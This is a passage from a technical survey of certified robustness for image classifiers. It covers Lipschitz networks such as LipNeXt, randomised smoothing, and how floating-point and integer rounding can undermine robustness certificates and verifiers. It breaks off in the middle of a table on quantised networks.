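*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the same check as a radius, the margin divided by √2 · L. Suppose a network with L = 1 produces the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.2, so the margin is 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7. At a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, the margin can fall by at most 0.20, so the prediction cannot change. The largest radius the check can certify for this input is 0.7/√2, or 0.49.

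The check is useful only if the limit on L is close to the true constant. The earlier example network, with the margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, has two linear layers with a constant of √2 each, so the product is 2, while the true constant is 1. At x = 0 the margin is 1.5, and the factor of √2 does not apply because this network outputs the margin directly. For a radius of 1, using the product means the margin could fall by 2, to −0.5, so the check fails. Using the true constant, it could fall only to 0.5, which would be enough for a certificate.

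In deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives products ranging from 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰ for standard networks with 50 and 110 layers.

### Layers that keep the constant at 1

The product is a loose bound when different layers stretch different directions. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2. The product is 4, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

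Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, and then

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖²

so W preserves the length of every vector. Any number of orthogonal layers in a row has a constant of exactly 1.

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Luo and colleagues review several ways to enforce it:

- The exponential map turns any skew-symmetric matrix, one that equals minus its own transpose, into an orthogonal one. In two dimensions, the skew-symmetric matrix holds a single angle and the result is a rotation by that angle.
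- The Cayley transform, (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, also starts from a skew-symmetric matrix B, but requires a matrix inversion.
- Björck's method repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which pulls every singular value towards 1. A singular value of 0.9 becomes 0.9855 after one round and 0.9997 after two.

Training must also produce large margins. An unconstrained network could enlarge its margins tenfold by multiplying all its scores by ten, but its Lipschitz constant would also rise tenfold, so the certified radius would stay the same. With the constant fixed at 1, the network can enlarge its margins only by separating the classes better.

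### LipNeXt

Most Lipschitz networks have been small, with at most 32 million parameters, because enforcing orthogonality takes a lot of computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled a new design to two billion. Each block of the network does the following:

1. It adds a learned value to each position in the image, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
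3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, with equal numbers going up, down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. It reverses the mixing with Rᵀ, multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix and adds a bias.
5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

No step can increase a distance. The shift replaces a convolution, which is how image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

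Training updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because the skew-symmetric matrix is small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough. Once per epoch, the software replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a strong earlier Lipschitz network, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three l2 radii.

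| Network | Parameters | Natural accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

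When trained without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting.

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network reached 57.0% natural accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% with synthetic images. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point above BRONet's better result, with 23 times as many parameters, although LipNeXt did not use synthetic images here. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt reached 41.0% natural and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet, an older and much smaller design.

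LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format with the range of float32 but only 8 bits of precision. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in this format, so it had to be trained in float32. BRONet uses Fourier transforms, whose complex numbers prevent it from fully using low-precision hardware. As a result, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. This improves only training speed. The certificate still assumes exactly orthogonal matrices and exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can invalidate it.

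### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns a base network f into a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the class that f is most likely to give the result. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues first used this to obtain certificates, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that the vote can justify. If the winning class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, g keeps its answer for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

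R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The reason is that the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change abruptly. Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would lose the most votes when the input moves by δ. It turns out to have a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to δ, and its vote falls from p to

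Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the vote from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%. Because a base classifier could behave this way, p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so adding noise gives a known bound that the base network lacks. In the example, this bound is 2, and 1.28 divided by 2 is again 0.64.

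The proof assumes nothing about the base network's size, design or activation function. This let Cohen and colleagues certify full-size ImageNet pictures, which no other certified defence could do at the time. They tested 500 of them:

| l2 radius | σ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

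More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. At a radius of 1, this 2019 result is still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%, though LipNeXt's certificates are not statistical.

### Samples, training and running time

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then another 100,000 to count how many fall in that class. From the count they calculate a lower confidence limit for p, which is too high in at most 0.1% of cases. If 90,000 copies fall in the class, the limit is 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.641 to 0.632. With 900 copies out of 1,000, the radius would be about 0.56. If the limit is one half or less, the method abstains. The largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, when all of them fall in the same class, is about 3.8σ.

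In this example, reducing the chance of a false certificate from 0.1% to one in a million, with the same 90,000 votes, lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a 0.1% chance rules smoothing out for security-critical uses and that a lower chance would require many more samples.

Their objection to the running time is stronger. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture on one graphics processor of the time. Classifying without computing a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of the pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An adversary can also force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie, even within the certified radius.

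The base network must classify noisy pictures well, so it must be trained on pictures with the same kind and level of noise as in certification. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 that used σ = 0.25 for certification, the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 62% for a network trained with σ = 0.25 and 19% for one trained with σ = 0.12. Other researchers have since combined the noise with adversarial training, or used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

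### Smoothing with integers only

That experiment comes from *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021), the first attempt to bring smoothing to integer hardware. Lin and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with a discrete version that takes only values on the network's grid, each value a having probability proportional to exp(−a²/2σ²). They wanted a theorem of the same form as Cohen and colleagues', but for this discrete noise and for perturbations that also lie on the grid. The device looks up Φ⁻¹ in a table and returns the squared radius to avoid taking a square root, so every step uses integers.

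They trained 8-bit networks with quantisation-aware training on noisy pictures. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a float32 network, for their method, and for an 8-bit network whose input pictures are rounded after ordinary Gaussian noise is added.

| σ | l2 radius | float32 | 8-bit, discrete noise | 8-bit, rounded noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 62% | 61% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 44% | 42% | 42% |
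| 0.50 | 0.50 | 43% | 39% | 33% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% | 28% | 14% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 22% | 18% | 9% |

Lin and colleagues' formula for certified accuracy excludes images on which the method abstained, so these figures are not directly comparable with other results. The discrete noise reduces accuracy slightly at low σ and by four or five points at σ = 1.

On a desktop processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 56 seconds with integers and 194 with floating point. Certifying a larger picture with fewer copies took 30 seconds with integers and 160 with floating point. On an iPhone 11, the float32 version took more than eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 picture.

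However, the proof has a gap. Voráček and Hein point out that it needs a set of noise values whose total probability is exactly the lower limit for p. A discrete distribution may have no such set. For example, on whole numbers with σ = 1, the noise is at most 0 with probability 0.70 and at most 1 with probability 0.94. The table returns 1 for a lower limit of either 0.75 or 0.90, but the corresponding set has probability 0.94. The certificates could still be correct, but the gap leaves them without a valid proof.

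Voráček and Hein's own method avoids the problem. They treat rounding as part of the base network, which takes an image with Gaussian noise and rounds every pixel to a whole number before classifying it. The original theorem still applies because it holds for any base network. The software doesn't need to generate the Gaussian noise, because the chance that a noisy pixel rounds to a given whole number is an area under the bell curve. It calculates these areas once in high precision, then picks each rounded pixel value by comparing a random 64-bit integer with a list of thresholds. If the integer exactly equals a threshold, that noisy copy of the image counts as a vote against the winning class.

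Voráček and Hein wanted to fix smoothing in floating point, where adding noise leaves traces in the last digits that a classifier can exploit. They built an example in which standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, although the answer changed at a distance of 0.82. Their own method certified a radius of 0.6 there. On ordinary networks the two methods gave nearly the same certified accuracy, for instance 60.0% and 60.2% at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The running times were also almost the same when the software reused the noise for all pictures, at 9.87 and 9.82 seconds per picture.

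Their networks ran in floating point, but the method should also work with an 8-bit network. One obstacle is that the noisy pixels range far beyond 0 to 255, so they don't fit into 8 bits. The first layer would have to accept wider integers, or the device would have to round the noisy picture to a coarser grid. The theorem holds in either case, although a coarser grid may reduce accuracy.

### When these routes suit a task

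An l2 certificate also covers an l∞ ball, but a much smaller one. An l∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an l2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an l2 radius of 0.5 covers an l∞ radius of 2.3/255. At that radius, Voráček and Hein report 60.0% certified and 83.6% natural accuracy, not far from MTL-IBP's 64.41% and 78.82% at 2/255. However, they tested only 500 pictures, and the network was pretrained on ImageNet. At 8/255 the l∞ methods are clearly better. Covering that ball takes an l2 radius of 1.74, and even at 1.5 the best of Voráček and Hein's networks certified 25.8%, compared with about 35% at 8/255 for IBP and related methods.

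Smoothing is more attractive for large pictures, where neuron-by-neuron bounds work poorly. On full-size ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% at an l2 radius of 2, which covers an l∞ radius of 1.3/255. CC-Dist certified 14.12% at an l∞ radius of 1/255 on reduced pictures.

A Lipschitz network is the natural choice when every answer needs a certificate immediately, as in a control system, and the developers can choose the network's design from the start. Smoothing suits a network whose design cannot change, if the application can wait or has many processors to run the noisy copies in parallel. Each processor needs only enough memory for the network itself. On a small battery-powered device, thousands of runs per picture are hard to justify even with 8-bit integers.

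### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make a model secure and may even harm security by encouraging false confidence. Their main point is that a certificate shows only that the model's answer stays the same near a given input. That answer may be wrong, and the input may already be the product of an attack. For example, a classifier that gives every picture the same class would receive a certificate for all of them.

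Brau and colleagues also distinguish between showing that a prediction is stable, which a certificate does, and showing that it is correct, which would require the true label. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

A certificate still limits what an attack can have done. Suppose an attack moves a picture by 0.5 and changes the class the network gives it. The attacked picture cannot have a valid certified radius above 0.5, because the original lies within that distance and has a different class. So if the adversary can move a picture by at most 0.5, and the operator accepts only answers with a certified radius above 0.5, every accepted answer is the one the network would have given to the original.

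Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an adversary who stays within the stated norm and radius, but real attackers have no reason to. They can rotate a picture or use a different norm. An l2 certificate of 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture does not cover an attacker who changes every pixel value by 0.01. Attackers can also use a published radius to narrow their search, since no change smaller than the radius can alter the predicted class. Cullen and colleagues would therefore show the radius only to trusted users, but this helps little if the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the radius too.

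Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none, and they reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits, and they reply that the people who decide whether to deploy a system often don't understand them. Both replies depend on how users behave, which they say still needs study, so complacency is a plausible risk that hasn't been measured. The argument is a good reason to state the norm and radius with every certificate, but a weaker reason to do without certificates.

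Finally, they ask for shared, audited code. They cite differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data with random noise, where researchers found that floating-point rounding could undermine guarantees that were correct in theory.

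## What the methods assume about arithmetic, and where floating point strains it

Robustness certificates share a weakness that researchers found in differential privacy. The proofs and training methods assume that networks compute with real numbers, but the networks run in floating point, where the proofs are only approximately valid. Voráček and Hein note that Lipschitz bounds, randomised smoothing, and methods that enclose the network's outputs all assume unlimited precision. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists seven verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. One is α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier built on CROWN.

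### What each method takes for granted

| Assumption | Methods that need it | In float32 | In 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients are useful | PGD, and all training by gradient descent | Holds | Fails: the slope is zero almost everywhere |
| Layers are piecewise linear, with few pieces | CROWN, branch and bound | Nearly holds | Fails: every activation is a staircase |
| Values have no upper limit | IBP, CROWN, Lipschitz networks | Holds up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Fails: values saturate |
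| Rounding is negligible | All certificates | Holds, except very close to a decision boundary or with manipulated weights | Fails |
| The order of summation is irrelevant | All certificates | Nearly holds | Holds, if the accumulator does not overflow |
| Noise is continuous | Randomised smoothing | Nearly holds | Fails, unless the proof covers the rounding |

Deep-learning software differentiates each layer's formula and ignores the rounding, which amounts to giving every rounding operation a derivative of 1. This approximation describes the running network well in float32 because the rounding steps are tiny. The straight-through gradient uses the same approximation for much larger steps.

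Branch and bound splits a ReLU into two linear pieces. An 8-bit activation can have up to 256 flat pieces, so a verifier that splits neurons completely may have to check 256 cases per neuron instead of two.

Saturation can eliminate a margin. Suppose the two highest scores are 9 and 7, and the output grid ends at 6. Saturation clamps both scores to 6, so the margin falls from 2 to 0. A verifier that leaves out this clamping would certify a different network from the one the device runs.

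IBP applies an activation function to the two ends of an interval, which is valid only if the function never decreases. Even float32 rounding can break this assumption. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the float32 version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. For an interval that contains 15 and ends at the second input, IBP would miss the higher output by about 0.00000006. ReLU avoids this problem because it involves no rounding.

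Randomised smoothing relies on heavy overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby pictures. Voráček and Hein found that floating point can almost eliminate this overlap. With σ = 1, they could change most channel values by at most 2/255 so that fewer than 99% of the noisy values from the original could also have come from the changed value. If this applies to half the channel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed picture is below 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. They built a classifier that ordinary smoothing certified to an l2 radius of 3 on all 1,000 test pictures, although every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The ordinary classifiers they tested did not seem to depend on these floating-point differences.

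### How large the errors are

Floating-point rounding error scales with the size of the value, while the maximum rounding error of an integer grid is the same across its range. An 8-bit grid that covers activations from 0 to 6 has a step of 6/255, or about 0.0235, and rounding to nearest can move a value by up to half a step. The table gives the largest error from a single rounding.

| Format | Largest error | For a value of 3 | For a value of 0.03 |
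|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 2⁻⁵³ of the value | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| float32 | 2⁻²⁴ of the value | 0.00000018 | 0.0000000018 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ of the value | 0.0015 | 0.000015 |
| 8-bit integer, 0 to 6 | half a step | 0.012 | 0.012 |

For a value of 3, the 8-bit rounding error can be about 66,000 times the float32 error and eight times the float16 error. For a value of 0.03, it can be 6.6 million times the float32 error. The 8-bit step is three times as large as an input radius of 2/255. An activation may change by more or less than the input did, but in 8-bit arithmetic, rounding and the adversary cause changes of similar size. In float32, the radius is tens of thousands of times larger than a typical rounding error.

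Errors also accumulate in sums. When a neuron adds n products, the standard bound on the total error is

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (sum of the absolute values of the products)

where u is the largest relative error of one operation. For a first layer with 3,072 inputs, the factor is about 0.00018 in float32. In float16 it is about 3.5, so the bound is larger than the sum it describes. This is a worst case in which every error has the same sign, and actual errors are usually much smaller.

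### Early attacks on verifiers

Rounding errors matter most when a verifier's bounds are tight. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened test images until MIPVerify could barely certify them, then searched for permitted perturbations at which rounding changed the network's prediction.

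They tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five ways of computing a convolution, for 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. The result depended heavily on how the convolution was computed. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and for 6 to 16 images with each of the other four.

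CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to exclude the borderline cases that the attack needs. Jia and Rinard nevertheless warn against relying on loose bounds, or on informal fixes such as verifying a slightly larger radius than the one reported, because neither comes with a guarantee.

Rounding can also make the certifier's calculation wrong. A linear classifier with weights w and bias b has an exact certified l2 radius of |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, so any upward rounding makes the computed radius too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for adversarial examples in the gap between the exact and computed radii. They found them for more than half of their random linear classifiers and for up to 15% of the inputs to an MNIST network when they measured the perturbation's length with ordinary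 floating-point software. The rates were lower, but not zero, when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the true length.

Subtracting a constant from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the data and the network. Jin and colleagues still found successful attacks within a radius reduced by 0.1. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This makes the computed radius safe but does not account for rounding in the network itself.

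### Why a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz certificates are usually loose because they use one bound for the whole input space. Murray investigated whether this looseness is large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

A Lipschitz bound proved for real arithmetic may not hold in floating point, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For example, if a neuron computes x + 1 in float32, the result at x = 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1. At the next representable x, which is only 2⁻⁴⁷ larger, the result rounds to 1 + 2⁻²³. The output changes 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much as the input, although x + 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in real arithmetic. Some largest ratio exists because float32 has finitely many values, but it is far too large to certify anything useful.

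Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a machine-checked proof and calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no rounding. The networks were classifiers for MNIST, for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and for CIFAR-10. Starting from a test image, the search crossed the decision boundary and then narrowed in on it. It found false certificates for every network, and stopped at 30 per network. The radii closely followed the precision of the format:

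| Format | l2 radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

Even the float16 radii are at least 15 times smaller than the standard radii for these networks, which are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. Murray then used PGD at the standard radii to search for an ordinary 8-bit picture that would refute a test image's certificate. The search found none for the three naturally trained networks. It could have missed some, but there is good reason to expect few or none, because a certificate can be refuted only if the rounding errors exceed both the margin left over after the check and the amount by which the Lipschitz constant overstates the effect of the perturbation. In float32 the errors are tiny, and most images pass the check comfortably.

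Murray manipulated the networks' weights to amplify rounding errors, reducing accuracy by less than two points. The search then refuted certificates for 24 test images from MNIST, 204 from Fashion-MNIST and 370 from CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images). The certifier could not detect the manipulation because the Lipschitz constants had not changed and the margins were nearly the same. A real-arithmetic certificate is therefore a reasonable guide for a float32 network that its users trained themselves, but not for one from an untrusted supplier.

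### A check that allows for rounding

Murray's solution is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and to bound separately how far the floating-point network can depart from it. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin. Let E₀ bound the rounding error in the margin at the original input x, and let E₁ bound it at every input in the ball. For any x′ in the ball:

1. The floating-point margin at x′ is at least the real margin at x′ minus E₁.
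2. The real margin at x′ is at least the real margin at x minus Lε.
3. The real margin at x is at least the floating-point margin at x minus E₀.

Together these give the condition for a certificate:

floating-point margin at x > Lε + E₀ + E₁

If the margin is 0.50, Lε is 0.42, and the two error bounds are 0.03 and 0.04, the input passes by 0.01. With a margin of 0.48 it would fail, although the check in real arithmetic would still accept it.

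The check calculates the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by at most its largest singular value, plus a small correction, and it adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its activations. For a layer with 512 inputs, activations of length 20, and a matrix of absolute weights that can stretch a vector by up to a factor of 10, the new error is at most about 513 × 2⁻²⁴ × 10 × 20, or 0.006. The check also confirms at each layer that no value can overflow, because the error formula would not apply if one did.

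The calculation needs an upper bound on each layer's largest singular value, because an underestimate would make the certificate unsound. Murray uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix A with AᵀA, squaring the largest singular value each time. After 12 rounds, the software takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the largest singular value, and then the 4,096th root to undo the squaring. For a matrix with 512 rows, the sum-of-squares formula alone can overestimate the largest singular value by a factor of 22.6, but the 4,096th root reduces the error to less than 0.1%. Tobler and colleagues did this with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray used float64 and added a bound on its rounding errors, which reduced the time for the whole network to 19.5 seconds.

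The table gives certified accuracy for three versions of the check: one that ignores rounding, one that uses the worst-case error bounds, and one that uses tighter bounds from measurements. EMNIST contains handwritten characters in either 62 or 47 classes. HIGGS is a particle-physics task with 28 input values.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
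| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The measurements come from running the same network in float64. The software measures the actual size of the activations and how far the float32 activations are from the float64 ones, then adds float64's own small error bound. On CIFAR-10 this recovers more than half of the loss, so much of the loss came from pessimistic bounds rather than actual rounding errors.

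The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses less than one point, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than the one for the adversary's perturbation.

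Voráček and Hein expected rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to be very small and easy to track. Murray's failed search at standard radii supports the expectation that the errors are very small for ordinary networks, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that tracking them can substantially reduce certified accuracy.

Methods that bound every neuron can lose even more certificates to rounding. Murray compared the check with GPUPoly, a verifier that encloses neurons between linear bounds, as CROWN does, and can account for rounding. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certified 41.26% when it ignored float32 rounding, 3.00% when it counted part of it, and 0.02% in its standard float32 mode. It widens its bounds separately for the rounding of each product, and this widening compounds through the layers. GPUPoly's task was also easier, because the l∞ box it certified lies inside Murray's l2 ball. Neither method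 lost any certificates by allowing for rounding in float64, but neither certified anything in float16.

Murray's check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop and rejected every false certificate from the searches. It certified nothing for the manipulated networks at the standard radii. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, although Murray expects the theory to extend to convolutions.

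### Sound in theory and sound in deployment

A verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the outputs of the real-arithmetic network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce.

A verifier that adds 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1 in that order gets exactly 1, with no rounding, so its interval is [1, 1]. This interval is correct in real arithmetic, but a float32 device that adds 2²⁴ and 1 first gets a final sum of 0, which lies outside it.

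Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds always contain the value computed in real arithmetic, but are certain to contain the value the deployed network computes only if the verifier follows a suitable order of operations. If the device always uses one known order, the verifier can use the same one. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier needs the orders that give the smallest and largest results, and adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce those results. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard in general.

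They tested eight verification methods on networks manipulated so that their answers changed with the precision or order of the arithmetic. Every method missed the changed behaviour in at least two of the networks. One of the methods was MN-BaB, which Mao and colleagues used for CTBench. Even a small change in the environment could have a large effect. One network's accuracy on a graphics processor rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the software processed ten images at a time instead of one.

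Ordinary networks show much smaller effects. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that the order of parallel additions alone can change the classification of inputs close to a decision boundary. It tested linear classifiers and networks for graph data, and found that ignoring such details can lead to overestimating robustness by up to 4.6%.

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers, VNN-COMP, has run into the same problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes counterexamples whose outputs changed when the organisers ran them on different hardware, so that some no longer violated the property being checked. The organisers therefore calculated a second set of results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

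Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, with a tolerance, one verifier may prove the original property while another finds a counterexample that is valid only under the relaxed rules, and both would count as correct. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the original limits exactly, and the organisers computed the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required values by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise a competitor that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on the chosen software.

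The usual file formats for networks do not define the correct output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks, describes convolution in one sentence without a mathematical definition. They want researchers either to verify the program that actually runs or to prove that a guarantee for the idealised network also holds for that program.

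Verifying the program directly is not yet practical. Manino and colleagues gave eight general software verifiers 912 problems in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and did not solve the rest.

A bound that covers every order of addition is more practical. The formula in Murray's check gives such a bound for ordinary sums of products, although the machine-checked proof assumes that the device adds the products one after another. The formula does not cover Winograd convolutions or accelerators with their own rounding rules.

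Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, and a coarse grid can give sums on floating-point hardware the same property. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of a step s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁, so that every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible floating-point error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. A verifier can then analyse the same function that the device computes. However, the grid also invalidates most of the assumptions behind robust training, and a network trained in floating point may lose much of its robustness when its weights and activations are rounded to the grid.

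### What floating-point networks can represent

Hwang and colleagues proved that for any robust classifier on the floating-point inputs between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network that gives the same answers and that IBP can prove robust at the same radius. Provably robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones, but this result rules out one possible explanation, that interval bounds and finite precision limit what such networks can compute.

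This follows from a more general theorem. For any target function with its values rounded to floating point, there is a network for which IBP finds the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box of inputs. The theorem covers most common activation functions, including ReLU, GELU and sigmoid. For ReLU, it also holds in two 8-bit floating-point formats, but it does not cover 8-bit integers.

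The corresponding theorem for real numbers is weaker. It applies only to continuous functions, and the interval bounds can come as close as desired to the true range but need not match it. Other researchers have proved that an exact match is impossible even for some simple piecewise linear functions. An exact match is possible in floating point because the network has to handle only finitely many inputs and boxes.

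Unlike most verifiers, Hwang and colleagues' method computes intervals by rounding to nearest and adding in the same fixed order as the network, so the intervals enclose the floating-point result instead of the result in real arithmetic. The guarantee therefore applies to the deployed network only if the device adds in the same order.

The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that training can find them or that they are small enough to use. Experiments by Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the practical obstacle is optimisation, since gradient descent often found worse networks when the bounds were tighter.

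## Checking a robust network after quantisation

A certificate for a floating-point network does not by itself prove anything about its 8-bit copy, because rounding turns the copy into a different function. Adding bits brings the copy closer to the original on average but does not make it steadily more robust. Rounding a single number is irregular in the same way. With one fractional bit, 5/16 rounds to 1/2. With two it rounds to 1/4, and with three to 3/8 if ties go up. The error shrinks from 3/16 to 1/16, but its sign changes with each added bit. If a network's answer depends on whether this number is above 0.3, the one-bit and three-bit versions agree with the original and the two-bit version does not.

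### Robust at one and three bits, vulnerable at two

Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network whose robustness changes in the same way. It has one input and two output scores, A and B. Score B is the unrounded input. Score A does not depend on the input. The network computes it by multiplying 1/2 by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, and multiplying by 3/2 again. These constants all fit on a grid with one fractional bit, so errors arise only when the hardware cuts off part of a product.

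| Fractional bits | 1/2 × 3/2 | 1 minus the result | × 3/2, giving score A |
|---|---|---|---|
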